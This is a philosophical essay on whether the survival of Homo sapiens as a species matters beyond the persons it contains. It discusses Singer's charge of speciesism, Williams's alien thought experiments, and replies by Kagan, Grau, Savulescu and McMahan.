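# Does belonging to Homo sapiens matter in judging human extinction?

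## The question and the terms it needs

Human extinction is the end of *Homo sapiens*, the biological species to which all living humans belong. Philosophers have recently begun to call the study of its ethics "existential ethics", which *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025) describes as an emerging field. Most arguments in the field concern the people who would die in the extinction, those who would never come to exist, and what they would have made or discovered. But extinction would also end a species, and it is not obvious whether that is a further loss or just another description of the same one.

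A thousand years from now, ten billion human beings might live on Earth. Alternatively, Earth might have ten billion persons who are not human, but whose lives are just as long and happy, with science, music, relationships and humour of the same quality. Perhaps their distant ancestors were human, or human engineers built them, or they arrived from another planet after the last humans had died peacefully of old age. Is anything missing from the second future? Anyone who answers no must think that human extinction is bad only because persons are lost, and that the right successors would prevent that loss. Those who think something is missing have to say what it is, and they cannot point to happiness, numbers or achievement, because the two futures are equal in all of those.

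### Species, persons and kinds of extinction

The word "humanity" is a poor guide here because it can mean either the species or the things people admire about it. Finneron-Burns collects examples of this ambiguity in *‘Humanity’*. In one, the philosopher Johann Frick imagines successive human generations that each start from scratch, not knowing that any earlier generation existed. He remarks that the species survives but much of what we mean by humanity does not. Finneron-Burns adds a catastrophe that leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can never rebuild the population. *Homo sapiens* would still exist, but hardly anyone who worries about extinction would feel reassured.

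"Species" here means only the biological group. Strictly, "human" covers the whole genus *Homo*, but Finneron-Burns notes that the other members died out long ago, and the species now goes extinct when its last individual dies. It is harder to say where a species stops and its descendants begin, and biologists have several competing concepts. A person is a self-conscious and at least minimally rational individual of any species or material. Humans and persons are easy to confuse because the two categories overlap almost completely at present, but neither contains the other, since a newborn baby is human but not yet a person in this sense, and an intelligent Martian would be a person without being human.

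Torres distinguished two kinds of extinction in the comments under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post that announced a survey of philosophers. In terminal extinction, the human population falls permanently to zero and humanity leaves no successors. In what Torres calls phyletic extinction, *Homo sapiens* becomes a new species. A plainer name for phyletic extinction is "extinction by transformation". Successors are non-human persons who exist after *Homo sapiens* and descend from it, were created by it, or take its place. If the persons in the second future descend from humans or were built by them, the extinction is not terminal, although every human is gone. If they came from another planet, they are successors only because they take humanity's place. Humanity did not leave them behind, so its extinction is terminal by Torres's definition, even though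 the world still has persons in it.

Torres also distinguishes going extinct, which is a process, from being extinct, which is the state that follows. The process might involve plague, war and terror, or nothing worse than a long decline in births. A bad process can make an extinction horrifying whatever the value of the species, so the comparison between the two futures has to leave the process out, which is why the last humans in the example died of old age.

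### Final value and partial reasons

If the species matters, it might have final value, meaning value for its own sake, apart from its usefulness to anyone. Frick claims that humanity has final value. Intrinsic value is narrower, and Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, uses the term for the value a thing has because of its internal properties, as opposed to its relations to other things. A perfect forgery of a letter from a dead friend would match the original in ink, paper and wording, so any special value the original has cannot be intrinsic. One might still treasure the original for its own sake, because of who wrote it. A species could likewise have final value because of its history, for example, so a defender of the species need not find something special in the human genome.

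A partial reason is one that someone has because of their own relation to a thing, and an outsider need not share it. Parents are the usual example. Jaquet, in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, observes that if Jill is Jim's daughter, it does not follow that Jill's interests matter more than other people's in any absolute sense, only that Jim owes them special consideration. Some philosophers have described a similar view about species, called "indexical speciesism", on which humans have no higher moral status than anyone else but owe one another something extra as fellow members. Someone who holds this view could accept that the second future is as good as the first and still have a reason, as a human being, to prefer the first.

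### Singer's charge

The best-known objection to giving the species any weight comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, author of *Animal Liberation* (1975). Richard Ryder had coined the word "speciesism" to draw a parallel with racism, and Singer adopted it for the same purpose (Jaquet 2025, *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*). Speciesism means giving the interests of one's own species more weight than the similar interests of others because of species membership. Treating species differently for another reason is not speciesist. For example, a school may admit children but not pigs because pigs have no interest in learning to read.

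Singer's argument starts from interests. Something is in a creature's interests if it is good for that creature, and two interests are equal if they contribute equally to the well-being of those who have them. Jaquet gives the example of Hugh, a human who likes Chopin, and Pete, a pig who likes mud. Suppose an hour of Chopin does Hugh as much good as an hour of mud does Pete. Under Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, similar interests count equally, whoever has them, so favouring Hugh because he is human would violate the principle.

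Singer defends the principle by appealing to human equality. Nearly everyone now believes that all humans are equal, yet people differ in strength, intelligence, kindness and every other measurable capacity, so the belief cannot be a report of fact. Singer takes it to be a rule about how to treat people's interests, and one worth having because it would still hold if we discovered some average difference between races or sexes. Racists and sexists break the rule by discounting the interests of people of another race or sex. But the rule makes no reference to species either. Pain is bad for a pig in the way it is bad for a person, and if skin colour is no ground for discounting a pain, Singer sees no better ground in the sufferer's species. *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (Singer 2016) still describes speciesism as a bias parallel in important respects to those behind racism and sexism, and *Animal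 Liberation Now* (Singer 2023) makes the case again.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan long found this compelling but came to doubt it. In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) argues that Singer fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. Jaquet reconstructs the objection as a dilemma about the word "similar". If similar interests are those with an equal effect on well-being, the principle looks false. When two prisoners are equally miserable for equally long, but one is innocent and the other is guilty of a terrible crime, many people think the innocent one's suffering should weigh more. If similar interests are instead those alike in every morally relevant respect, the principle avoids this counterexample but no longer rules out speciesism, because a speciesist can reply that species is one of the relevant respects.

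Singer chose the first reading and pointed out that equal consideration can justify punishing the guilty, since punishment deters crimes against future victims. Jaquet thinks this misses the point, and that seems right, because the intuition was that deserved suffering matters less in itself, regardless of whether it deters crime. Jaquet's objection to the argument from human equality is more damaging. A principle of equal consideration for *human* interests would explain our belief in human equality just as well. To extend the principle to pigs, Singer needs a further premise that species makes no difference, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

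Jaquet repairs the argument by stating that premise openly. Species membership is a merely biological property, meaning that it entails nothing about a creature's mind, and merely biological properties do not affect how much consideration we owe to someone's interests. The same is true of skin colour, eye colour and sex. Perhaps surprisingly, it is also true of biological parenthood, since a parent of one adopted and one biological child would be wrong to give the biological child's interests more weight because of descent. James Rachels, an earlier critic of speciesism, used the example of a science-fiction story about a schoolteacher from Mars who is psychologically just like a human being, but whose pupils torment him for having a different kind of body.

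This argument is better than the original for anyone who does not already share Singer's utilitarianism, but its support is mostly inductive. Other merely biological properties turn out not to matter, so species is supposed not to matter either. An opponent can reply that species is the exception. Bernard Williams in effect did so when he defended a prejudice in favour of human beings. Kagan thinks most people are not speciesists at all. He leans instead towards modal personism, the view that persons, and non-persons who could have been persons, count for more than other animals.

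### What follows about extinction

Even if Singer is right, human extinction matters no less than people had thought. If an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow, billions of individuals would lose their lives, their plans and each other, and under the principle of equal consideration every one of those losses counts in full. A human death can still be worse than a fish's, because the principle gives equal weight to similar interests, and a woman halfway through raising a family has interests in going on living that a fish probably lacks. The principle does change how humans compare with other persons, since the deaths of a billion Martians with similar lives would be just as bad as the deaths of a billion humans.

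*Homo sapiens*, as a species, has no well-being of its own and hence no interests to weigh. Singer's principle therefore gives no grounds for complaint on the species' behalf when it disappears, but it does not rule out that the disappearance is a loss. Someone can think a species has final value, as a cathedral or an old language might, without discounting anybody's pain. This view begins to conflict with Singer's principle when that value competes with interests, for instance if someone would let a thousand Martians die to save nine hundred humans who each have no more at stake.

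There is also an indirect effect. Jaquet warns that if speciesism is both common and wrong, we should distrust common intuitions about how much animals count. The same distrust can extend to a feeling that the second future is sadder. That feeling might reflect a real value or the bias that Singer described, and we can't tell which from the feeling alone.

### A test for what the species adds

To make the question exact, we can write the value of a future as v(S,P), where S is 1 if *Homo sapiens* exists in it and 0 if not, and P is 1 if persons exist in it and 0 if not. Then v(1,1) is for a future with humans who are persons, as now, and v(0,1) is for one with persons but no humans. v(1,0) is for a future with humans, none of whom is a person, and v(0,0) is for one with neither humans nor persons.

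The species contributes v(1,1) − v(0,1) where there are persons and v(1,0) − v(0,0) where there are none. This section compares three views of the species, assuming that the persons in a future, with all their happiness and achievements, are worth 100.

| View of the species | v(1,1) | v(0,1) | v(1,0) | v(0,0) | Species adds, with persons | Species adds, without persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
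| No value | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed value of 10 | 110 | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of 10, but only together with personhood | 110 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

On the first view, successors avert the whole loss. On the other two, they avert 100 of the 110, and the remaining 10 is lost because the species is gone. These numbers are arbitrary, and a defender of the species might replace the 10 with 1 or 90. The zero point is also arbitrary, since adding a thousand to the value of every future leaves both differences unchanged, so nobody has to decide first how good or bad an empty planet is.

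The test works only if the futures match in other respects. The two with persons must contain equally many, equally happy ones. The two without persons are trickier, because humans who had lost their reason could still enjoy a meal or suffer from toothache. Compare them with a lifeless planet and v(1,0) may well come out higher for the sake of those pleasures alone, which Singer would count like any others. The fair comparison is with equally many animals of some other species, living equally comfortable lives. (The table leaves this animal welfare out. Put 5 into both futures and nothing changes in the last column.)

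The last two columns can differ because the species, if it is worth something, need not be worth the same everywhere. Kagan (1988) named the contrary line of thought in *The additive fallacy*. He was criticizing what he calls the contrast argument, which Brown explains with a well-known example from Rachels. One man drowns his young cousin. Another sets out to do the same, finds the boy already drowning, and stands by. The two seem equally wicked. Rachels inferred that the difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in itself, and so makes none in euthanasia. Kagan objected that this follows only if each factor makes its own separate contribution and the contributions simply add up. A factor could make no difference in one setting and count heavily in another.

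Brown's clearest example of such a pattern is a view with roots in Kant, on which happiness is good in the virtuous and bad in the vicious. We can score the four combinations 6 for virtuous and happy, 4 for virtuous and unhappy, 2 for vicious and unhappy, and 0 for vicious and happy. Happiness then adds 2 if the person is virtuous and subtracts 2 if the person is vicious. This view is coherent even though it gives happiness no single value.

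Brown shows that we can always restore addition by valuing the parts differently, but that doing so achieves very little. The crude rule, that the value of X-and-Y is the value of X plus the value of Y, fails because it counts overlapping parts twice. If Y is X itself, the value of X must equal twice the value of X, so it must be zero. A careful rule adds up only parts that do not overlap, and it can fit any assignment of values to whole outcomes. For the third row of the table, Brown's formula gives −40 to the denial that there are humans who are persons, −30 to the denial that there are persons without humans, and 70 each to the denials of the two remaining futures. An ordinary human future makes the last three denials true, so its value is −30 + 70 + 70 = 110, as required. The other three futures also get the right values. But these negative facts serve only to make the sums work, and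 nobody cares about them for their own sake. Brown concludes that for practical purposes what matters is how whole outcomes compare.

In judging extinction, then, evidence about one column does not carry over to the other. Someone might be convinced that a planet of mindless humans would be no better than a planet of equally contented sheep. That puts a zero in the last column, which the third view predicts while still putting 10 in the column before. Someone who was indifferent to whether Martians replaced humans would put a zero in the column where persons are present, but that would not settle whether the mindless planet has any extra value. Kagan's point only blocks the inference from one column to the other. It gives no reason to believe that the columns differ, and anyone who says that species matters only when personhood is present should be able to explain why personhood makes the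 difference.

The test can also give *Homo sapiens* a zero on both sides of a common division in writing on extinction. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, contrasts the welfare aggregation view, on which the value of humanity's future is just the total goodness of the lives in it, with additional value views, on which humanity's survival has some value beyond that. On the first view, *Homo sapiens* gets a zero in both columns. But it may get a zero on an additional value view too. Frick's list of what is special about humanity includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and art, music and science, and the persons in the second future have all of these. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) splits additional value views into "outright" and "conditional" ones and argues that many conditional views escape recent attacks to which outright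 views are open. The distinction between the second and third rows of the table is similar, but it concerns the species in particular.

### A worse future and a reason to prevent it

A figure for v is a judgement of how good a future is, and people often move straight from that to what anyone ought to do, but this step needs an argument. Owen Clifton, who wrote a paper on extinction and the value of rational activity, reports a common objection to utilitarian accounts, that we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people. Someone who accepts this might agree that a future with more happy persons would be better but deny that anybody has a duty to bring them into existence.

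Frick also argues that we can respond to a thing's final value by cherishing, protecting or respecting it, without being committed to wanting more things of its kind. Finneron-Burns agrees that we can value the Great Sphinx of Giza without wishing to build another, but she thinks the comparison fails for humanity because humans die. A forest is a closer comparison, since respecting it does not require planting a second forest but does require new trees in the first, or it will soon be gone. If *Homo sapiens* has final value of this kind, there is probably some reason to have human children. How strong that reason is remains a further question, because the species' value might have to be weighed against a great deal of suffering.

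There can also be a reason to prevent human extinction without any difference in value. Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, whom Fanciullo discusses, argue that letting humanity end would wrong people in the past who made grave sacrifices for later generations. A debt to those people would not depend on whether honoring it makes the world better. Reasons can also be partial. A woman in the last human generation might have good reason, out of loyalty, to want her own kind to go on. A Martian who found v(1,1) and v(0,1) exactly equal and had no preference between the two futures would not be making a mistake.

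## Aliens who would reform or remove humanity

Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of such loyalty to humankind in *The Human Prejudice* (2008), a lecture published after his death. Most of it responds to Singer's arguments about animals, but near the end Williams imagines wise and kindly aliens who might decide that things would go better without us, and asks whether we should go along with them.

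### Important to whom?

Renaissance writers in the tradition of Petrarch celebrated the excellence of man, while Luther thought man was hideously fallen and unable to remedy this alone. Both sides assumed that the human condition was a central concern of God or the cosmos. Williams finds a relic of that belief in Bertrand Russell's gloomy passages about the tiny earth and the pitiless universe, because someone who finds the size of the universe depressing still thinks there is a cosmic scale of importance and that we rank very low on it.

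Williams denies that any such scale exists. Human lives therefore cannot fall short on it, and they can be important only to somebody. When people put human beings first, they need only mean that human beings "are more important to us", which is hardly surprising, since we are human.

Singer would say that this still gives no reason, and that a preference without a reason is a prejudice. Williams replies by looking at how racists and sexists have talked. Few of them thought that "she's a woman" was a reason by itself. They either discriminated without saying why or, when asked for a justification, made claims about women's intellect or character. Those claims were false and self-serving, but they could at least have counted as reasons if true. By contrast, people openly give "it's a human being" as a reason and have no further reason behind it. If we hear that there are human beings inside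 a burning building, we send all the help we can without asking how intelligent they are.

Pointing to language or culture does not help either, since they have no obvious bearing on why we may eat other animals or spray insects. The claim that it is simply better for a cultured species to flourish relies again on a cosmic scale of value. In any case, Williams adds, few things in evolution are as spectacular as the diversity of insects.

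The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected in 2010 that Williams's contrast between racism and favoring humans is an accident of history. He argued that racists could treat race as a reason that needs no further justification, and that humans could offer bad rationalizations for favoring their own species, such as that only humans have souls. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams on the grounds that he was describing how these attitudes work in practice and never said that they had to work that way. That is fair to the text, but it means the contrast gives Williams's argument little support. Williams concedes that a preference nobody can support may just be a very deep prejudice.

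The burning building example is also open to question. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* suggest that we would not make the same effort to save a human in a permanent vegetative state. Fire brigades probably would. But Savulescu points out that hospitals do disconnect such patients' feeding tubes, so even in ordinary practice, being human does not alone determine how we treat someone.

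### Why prefer persons?

Singer and his allies would judge each individual by properties such as self-awareness and rationality rather than by whether it is human. On this view, called personism, persons count for more because they are persons, whatever their species. Williams asks why these properties should matter morally if being human does not.

We might answer that we value self-awareness and rationality, and could hardly value anything without them. Williams accepts this but thinks it gives personism no advantage, because we value human beings too. Or we might say that a world with rational, self-aware creatures in it is better. Williams thinks this again relies on the cosmic scale, and on the comforting thought that our own best features are "being cheered on by the universe". On his view, neither answer justifies preferring persons any better than we can justify preferring humans.

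If Williams is right, people who think human extinction would involve no loss if non-human persons succeeded us start from something they happen to care about, just as people who value the human species itself do. The first group may suppose that their position is neutral and that only the second group needs to justify its view.

However, even when two preferences are on the same footing, one can be easier to defend than the other. The teaching notes question why a critic of human privilege should need a cosmic point of view, since the judgement that humans are not more important is as much a human judgement as its opposite. They add that someone who values complex culture has given a reason, and that this reason applies to any animal with culture, whereas "it's human" applies only to us.

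Savulescu goes further and says that the badness of pain gives us a reason to relieve it whether or not we care. Philosophers call this an external reason. Williams thought there were none, holding that people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. Savulescu finds this alarming, since parents who did not care about their children would then have no reason to care. Grau replies that for Williams deliberation includes imagination and can change what a person cares about, so indifferent parents may well have a reason they haven't yet seen. He adds that if external reasons do exist, one of them might be a reason for humans to care about humanity. That is possible, but neither Grau nor Savulescu argues for the particular external reason his position would need.

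### The observer who feels everything

Singer, as a utilitarian, would not base his case on the grandeur of personhood. Many utilitarians explain the equal consideration of interests by imagining an ideal observer who knows everything and cares about everyone equally. Our sympathy fades with distance, whether in miles, family, nation or species, and the observer is supposed to show us what we would feel without that distortion.

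Williams thinks that taking on every pain that any creature is feeling at one moment would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who let that experience guide their actions would annihilate the planet if they could. If he is right, following the model that was meant to correct our bias would mean favoring extinction for humans and everything else.

Singer answered Williams in *Peter Singer Under Fire* (2009), a volume of exchanges with critics. Williams's observer judges as a negative utilitarian would, wanting as little suffering as possible and giving no weight to happiness. Singer says he has never been a negative utilitarian. An observer who also counted pleasure, he argues, would have to be an extreme pessimist to want the planet gone. Savulescu makes the same point.

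According to Grau, Williams deliberately chose the simplest version of the model and meant his point to apply to every version. An observer who resembled us at all would be in such torment that the world's pleasures would be little consolation. Grau compares this with *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which Ivan asks Alyosha whether he would agree to make all mankind happy if it required torturing one small child to death, and Alyosha says no. Grau acknowledges that refusing to create such a world is different from destroying one that already exists.

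Singer seems to have the stronger argument here. The horror of feeling every pain at once shows that a human mind could not bear it, but not that the pleasures count for less. People can also weigh suffering without undergoing it, as a health minister does when deciding which of two epidemics to fight first. Nor does Singer take the model literally. According to a review of *Peter Singer Under Fire* in The New York Review of Books, he uses the "point of view of the universe" as a metaphor for the human capacity to care impartially about all sentient beings. Williams agrees that we have reasons to extend our sympathies to other animals, and calls doing so a human disposition, but he doesn't think it has authority over all our other dispositions.

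### From invaders to managers

Williams says that because no other species on Earth can argue with us, the only question about animals is how we should treat them. He thinks this distinguishes the human prejudice from racism and sexism, since a white man who thinks the only question about women or people of colour is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. He uses the aliens to show what happens when another species can argue with us.

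If aliens come to destroy us, as in the film *Independence Day*, the ethical question is easy and we defend ourselves. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that anyone who justifies eating animals by their lower intelligence must let much more intelligent visitors eat us. Williams thinks it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights at that point. The question is also fairly easy if visitors come to help us in ways we recognize as help.

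Next Williams imagines aliens who are kind but revolting. What seem to be their faces seethe with what look like worms, and they would like to live close to us. A philosopher might say that their benevolence is morally significant and their ugliness is not. But Williams also supposes that nobody who has seen them can ever forget how they look, and that they hope, gently, to make the rest of the world more like themselves.

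The alien managers are an even harder case. They are moderately good-looking, extremely reasonable, and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned from experience that too much species pride or cultural independence leads to trouble, so they propose to rid us painlessly of our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. Would an opponent of speciesism want to join them on principle, rather than just because resistance is hopeless?

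This is a case of assimilation, not extinction. Nobody dies, people go on having human children, and *Homo sapiens* survives whichever side wins. Both outcomes have the form v(1,1) in the test for what the species adds, so we cannot use the case to measure the value of the species. The managers threaten part of what people admire or cling to in humanity, and someone could fight to keep that part without caring about the species. Williams himself compares the case to a people such as the Basques defending their identity against assimilation, and Basques who lose their language and customs are still *Homo sapiens*.

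Williams expects humans to split into collaborators and resisters, and the resisters to rally under a slogan like "Defend humanity", which appeals to loyalty to their species or identity with it. His main claim is that we already have this ethical concept and use it whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We have never needed to spell it out, because no other creature we know could appeal to its own species in the same way. He grants that group loyalty has a record of coercive rhetoric, lies about outsiders and violence, but he also respects the energy and particular character it can give a life.

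The collaborators might appeal to principles that every rational being, alien or human, could accept. Williams points out that such principles need not settle how two species should live together, and the best arrangement might be a non-aggression pact and keeping well apart. If the two have to live together, however, the shared principles may well count against our prejudices. Anyone who thinks those principles override local attachments should then agree to the managers' programme.

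### Whether they might rightly remove us

Williams finally supposes that the aliens, still benevolent and very well informed, conclude that our prejudices are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never be better until we are gone. He does not say that they would conclude this, or that the collaborators would have to agree. But he does not see how collaborators who hesitated could be sure that their reluctance was not, by their own standards, another self-serving prejudice. The only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

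Singer answered in 2009, in a passage Grau quotes, that he is on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair-minded and far-sighted judge could find our removal to be the only way to avoid much greater misery. But if it were, he said, we should reject our tribal instincts. He said much the same on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2023). When the economist Tyler Cowen remarked that he knew of no utilitarian who would fight on the aliens' side, Singer replied that he would. He first assumed that the aliens were wise and gave human interests their full weight. Cowen then asked him to suppose that they were not wise, only happier than we are. Singer still sided with them, because their victory would produce more happiness overall.

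Savulescu suggested that self-interest can justify resisting the aliens even where morality demands surrender, much as a man might have most reason to desert when his country requires him to die for it. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether a universal morality could justify resistance, and Savulescu's justification lies outside morality.

Grau is right about that, but personists have another reply, because they need not be utilitarians. They can say that each human being is a person with a right not to be killed to make the galaxy more orderly, and they would say the same of Martians if humans proposed to remove them. They can resist on principle without feeling any loyalty to the species. Williams's question is therefore a harder problem for utilitarians than for personists in general.

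For the same reason, most readers' horror at this last case is poor evidence that the species matters. They may only be horrified by the killing. The two futures also differ in how well things go, since the aliens want us gone in order to improve things. In a fairer comparison, the aliens would ask only that we have no more children, and would then take our place and do exactly as well as our descendants would have done. Someone who still refused might be acting out of loyalty to the species, but they might also just want a family.

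### Silicon neighbours

Savulescu's most persistent complaint is that species membership is arbitrary. Being human, he says, is just a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed with other humans, and neither seems worth caring about in itself. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people on Earth, perhaps including our colleagues, bus drivers and husbands, have a chemistry based on silicon instead of carbon. Presumably we would be astonished for a while and then carry on as before, which suggests to Savulescu that species never mattered to us.

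Grau agrees about how we would react but rejects the conclusion. He thinks the morally important concept is the everyday concept of the human, a kind to which we belong and which people cared about long before anyone knew of genes. Unlike the biologist's classification, this concept is inherently evaluative. Grau quotes the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who says that the essence of *Homo sapiens* is a genetic code, but that the idea of humankind which grew out of our responses to one another has little to do with that code. On Grau's account, our silicon neighbours would count as human in the everyday sense, so the thought experiment shows only that the biological concept lacks moral weight. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Patrone, 2013) also takes Williams's side against Savulescu, and Grau reads her as denying that the concept of the human is a simple biological one.

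This answer largely gives up the claim about *Homo sapiens*. Suppose a disease kills everyone in the carbon half, and the silicon half mourn them and carry on the world's schools, jokes and religions. The biological species is then extinct, but by Grau's concept humanity has survived, though terribly reduced, and he can point to no loss beyond the deaths. The everyday concept may well deserve the moral weight he gives it, but that doesn't show that v(1,1) is greater than v(0,1) when S stands for the biological species.

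Grau mentions that the philosopher Timothy Chappell describes the silicon case differently, as showing that we would accept more than one species as moral persons. Grau doubts that the difference matters much. Perhaps it doesn't matter for the ethics of animals, but it determines whether we would count as extinct if the carbon half died out. Chappell's description implies that our species would have ended, while Grau's implies that humanity would still exist.

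It is also uncertain whether Williams would have wanted this defence. When he explains the standard view that Singer attacks, he takes "human being" to mean "an animal belonging to a particular species, our species". His resisters are loyal to their species, and he notes that nobody need worry about them interbreeding with the aliens. He may have had a loose, common-sense idea of species in mind, but even that would not easily cover creatures with a separate origin and a different chemistry.

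Grau's concept differs from the concept of a person, since newborn babies and people with advanced dementia are human in the everyday sense whether or not they count as persons. Rachels's Martian schoolteacher is harder to classify. He thinks and feels as we do, but his pupils know that he comes from elsewhere, whereas the silicon people have belonged to our families all along. If sharing our lives in this way makes the silicon people human, the concept may include some successors and exclude others whose minds are just as good.

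### How much loyalty can justify

Critics can accept loyalty to our species and still question how much it justifies. Jeff McMahan defends moral individualism, the view that how we may treat someone depends on that individual's own properties and not on the group to which they belong. But in *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor, he allows that special relations can give us real reasons. A mother has much more reason to protect her own child from harm than to protect a stranger's, but her reason not to kill a stranger's child is almost as strong as her reason not to kill her own. Similarly, sharing a species with someone might strengthen our reasons to help them without permitting us to harm members of other species.

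McMahan adds that special relations differ in strength. We owe our children a great deal because they are ours, but we owe a fellow citizen we have never met only slightly more than we owe a foreigner. He complains that Williams never says where shared species falls in this range, and he places it at the weak end, next to shared race.

McMahan reads Williams's lecture as a defence of eating meat. This is not quite fair, since Williams says that critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies, but McMahan's two objections still apply to extinction. If a rescuer with one ship could save either a colony of humans or an equally large colony of Martians, loyalty to humans might properly settle the choice. It would not justify killing the Martians for their ship. It might not even justify saving nine hundred humans rather than a thousand Martians, because if shared species is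 as weak a tie as McMahan thinks, it may not outweigh a hundred lives.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, show why the comparison with race is awkward for Williams. Two strangers are drowning on one side of a pier and your brother on the other. Most of us think you may save your brother. If the lone swimmer merely shared your race, that would not justify saving him instead of the two strangers. So a shared category seems to justify favouritism only if the attachment is valuable in some way, and anyone who favours humans on this basis has to say what is valuable about being of the same species. Williams's best reason for treating species differently from race was that animals can't argue with us. The Martians can, so his reason fails in exactly the cases where successors might replace us.

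Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, offers a defence that does not depend on loyalty. Singer and the animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan had argued that if animals' lack of speech permits us to treat them differently, we would have to treat some brain-damaged humans the same way. Diamond thinks this misdescribes how we come to see human beings as mattering. A human corpse, for instance, has no reason, speech or interests, yet almost everyone would find it monstrous to eat one, simply because it was a human being. Grau uses this example against Savulescu's claim that we really care only about the characteristics of persons. McMahan has admitted that a moral individualist would find it hard to justify customs such as not eating the dead, but asks whether that is a reason to doubt individualism or the customs.

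Kieran Setiya's *Humanism* (2018) offers a second defence along these lines. It argues that we have reason to care about human beings that we do not have to care about other animals, and that human beings have rights against us that other animals lack. The view is meant to respect the equal worth of people born with severe cognitive disabilities, whom personism seems to rank below everyone else, and this is a serious advantage. But Setiya and Diamond are both concerned with how we should treat human beings who live or have lived. One can think that every human being has a special claim on our care without thinking that the world is better for containing human beings, or that humanity ought never to end.

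### Siding with humans and judging the world

Williams could not have claimed that a world without humans is worse, period, since he denied that anything is important, period. Pugh and colleagues also read him this way, and compare him with the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who gave two reasons for preserving human beings. One is that they exhibit a certain form of value, and the other is that "they are us". The first is like a reason not to knock down the Great Pyramid even to build a finer one on the same spot, and a Martian tourist could share it. The second, which is the only kind Williams gives, is like a family's attachment to a shabby dining table that a much-loved relative built. A furniture dealer could see no value in the table without being mistaken.

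Members of any species can appeal to loyalty of that kind. If humans set out to improve or remove the Martians, Martian resisters would be just as justified in siding with their own species. Loyalty would then give humans a reason to prefer the future with humans in it and Martians a reason to prefer the one with Martians, and no single ranking of the two futures can fit both preferences.

Williams can reply that, without a cosmic point of view, "worse" can only mean worse from some point of view, and ours is the only one we have so far. By that standard we can call a world without humans worse, as we might a world without music. This reply works best if nobody comes after us. Williams quotes with approval Nietzsche's fable of the clever animals on a distant planet who invented knowledge and then died, after which it was as though nothing had happened. But if our successors are persons, they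 have a point of view too, and they could find nothing missing from a future that is theirs instead of ours. Williams allows that we might meet creatures whose point of view we could respect.

In Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Singer whether human extinction would be less of a tragedy if there were many intelligent aliens too far away to reach us. Singer said the loss would be the same, a certain amount of happiness, however much happiness existed elsewhere. On this view, the loss is as real for a Martian as for us, and equally happy successors would fully make up for it.

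Williams's conclusion may not apply to all humans, even as a claim about what humans have reason to do. Singer says that he has no particular loyalty to his species. On Williams's own theory of reasons, Singer has a reason to side with humanity only if sound deliberation, starting from something he already cares about, could lead him to do so. He presumably cares about particular human beings, and that might be enough. But it might lead him only to protect those people, and loyalty to people now alive does not obviously extend to future generations.

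## Persons who are not human and humans who are not persons

Loyalty to humankind could give someone a reason to side with humans even if humans count for no more than anyone else. A more basic question is how much an individual counts and whether that depends on species. Kagan discussed this in his 2016 paper against Singer, and two examples show why it is difficult. Superman is a person, but he comes from the planet Krypton and is not human. The second example is a human infant who suffered brain damage in the womb and will never be rational or self-conscious, though she can feel pain and comfort. She is human but not a person and, unlike a healthy newborn, can't become one.

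Many people feel that Superman and a human infant both matter more than a dog. Superman is a person but not a human, and the infant is a human but not a person, so neither a rule that humans count for more nor a rule that persons count for more covers both. Kagan's modal personism covers both without giving any weight to membership in *Homo sapiens*. If it works, it explains why people think every human being is special, but it gives them no reason to want the species to continue once there are other persons.

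### What makes a view a prejudice

Kagan begins by defending speciesism against Singer's charge of prejudice, although he ends up with a different view. The fullest reconstruction of his argument is in the doctoral thesis *Five Misguided Attempts to Defend Speciesism* (Ross 2020), in which Ross mostly sides with Singer. Singer holds that only the intensity and duration of pain matter, no matter who feels it. Kagan asks why it could not also matter whose pain it is, and his example of the innocent and the guilty prisoner is meant to show that it can.

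Ross explains that example differently. We would free the innocent man even if he enjoyed prison and the guilty one suffered terribly, so we may be responding to the injustice of locking him up rather than giving his pain extra weight. This is a good point about whom to release, but it doesn't apply if neither man can leave and the prison doctor has one dose of painkiller. Many people would still give it to the innocent man. Even so, as Ross also says, the case shows at most that desert matters, and Kagan needs a further argument to show that species matters too.

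Kagan also proposes defining prejudice as holding a view on evidence that one "wouldn't otherwise consider adequate". Racists, on his account, cite supposed facts about intelligence or character and cling to them despite contrary evidence, which is close to what Williams said. A speciesist could do the same by insisting, say, that every human is cleverer than every ape. But another speciesist might find it intuitive that human pain counts for more. If she also trusts her moral intuitions on other subjects, she applies the same standard throughout, so by Kagan's definition she is not prejudiced, though she may be wrong.

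Singer replied that this misses what is bad about prejudice. The worst thing about slave traders, he argued, was surely that they did not care about the interests of Africans, not that they had poor standards of evidence about Africans' capacities. According to Jaquet, Singer also complained that Kagan was attacking a straw man, since Singer's objection to speciesism had always been that it breaches equal consideration. Ross defends Kagan against part of this reply, arguing that a test for recognizing prejudice need not explain why prejudice is bad. Ross adds that Singer's own definition, which says that prejudiced people rely on irrelevant properties, doesn't explain why either.

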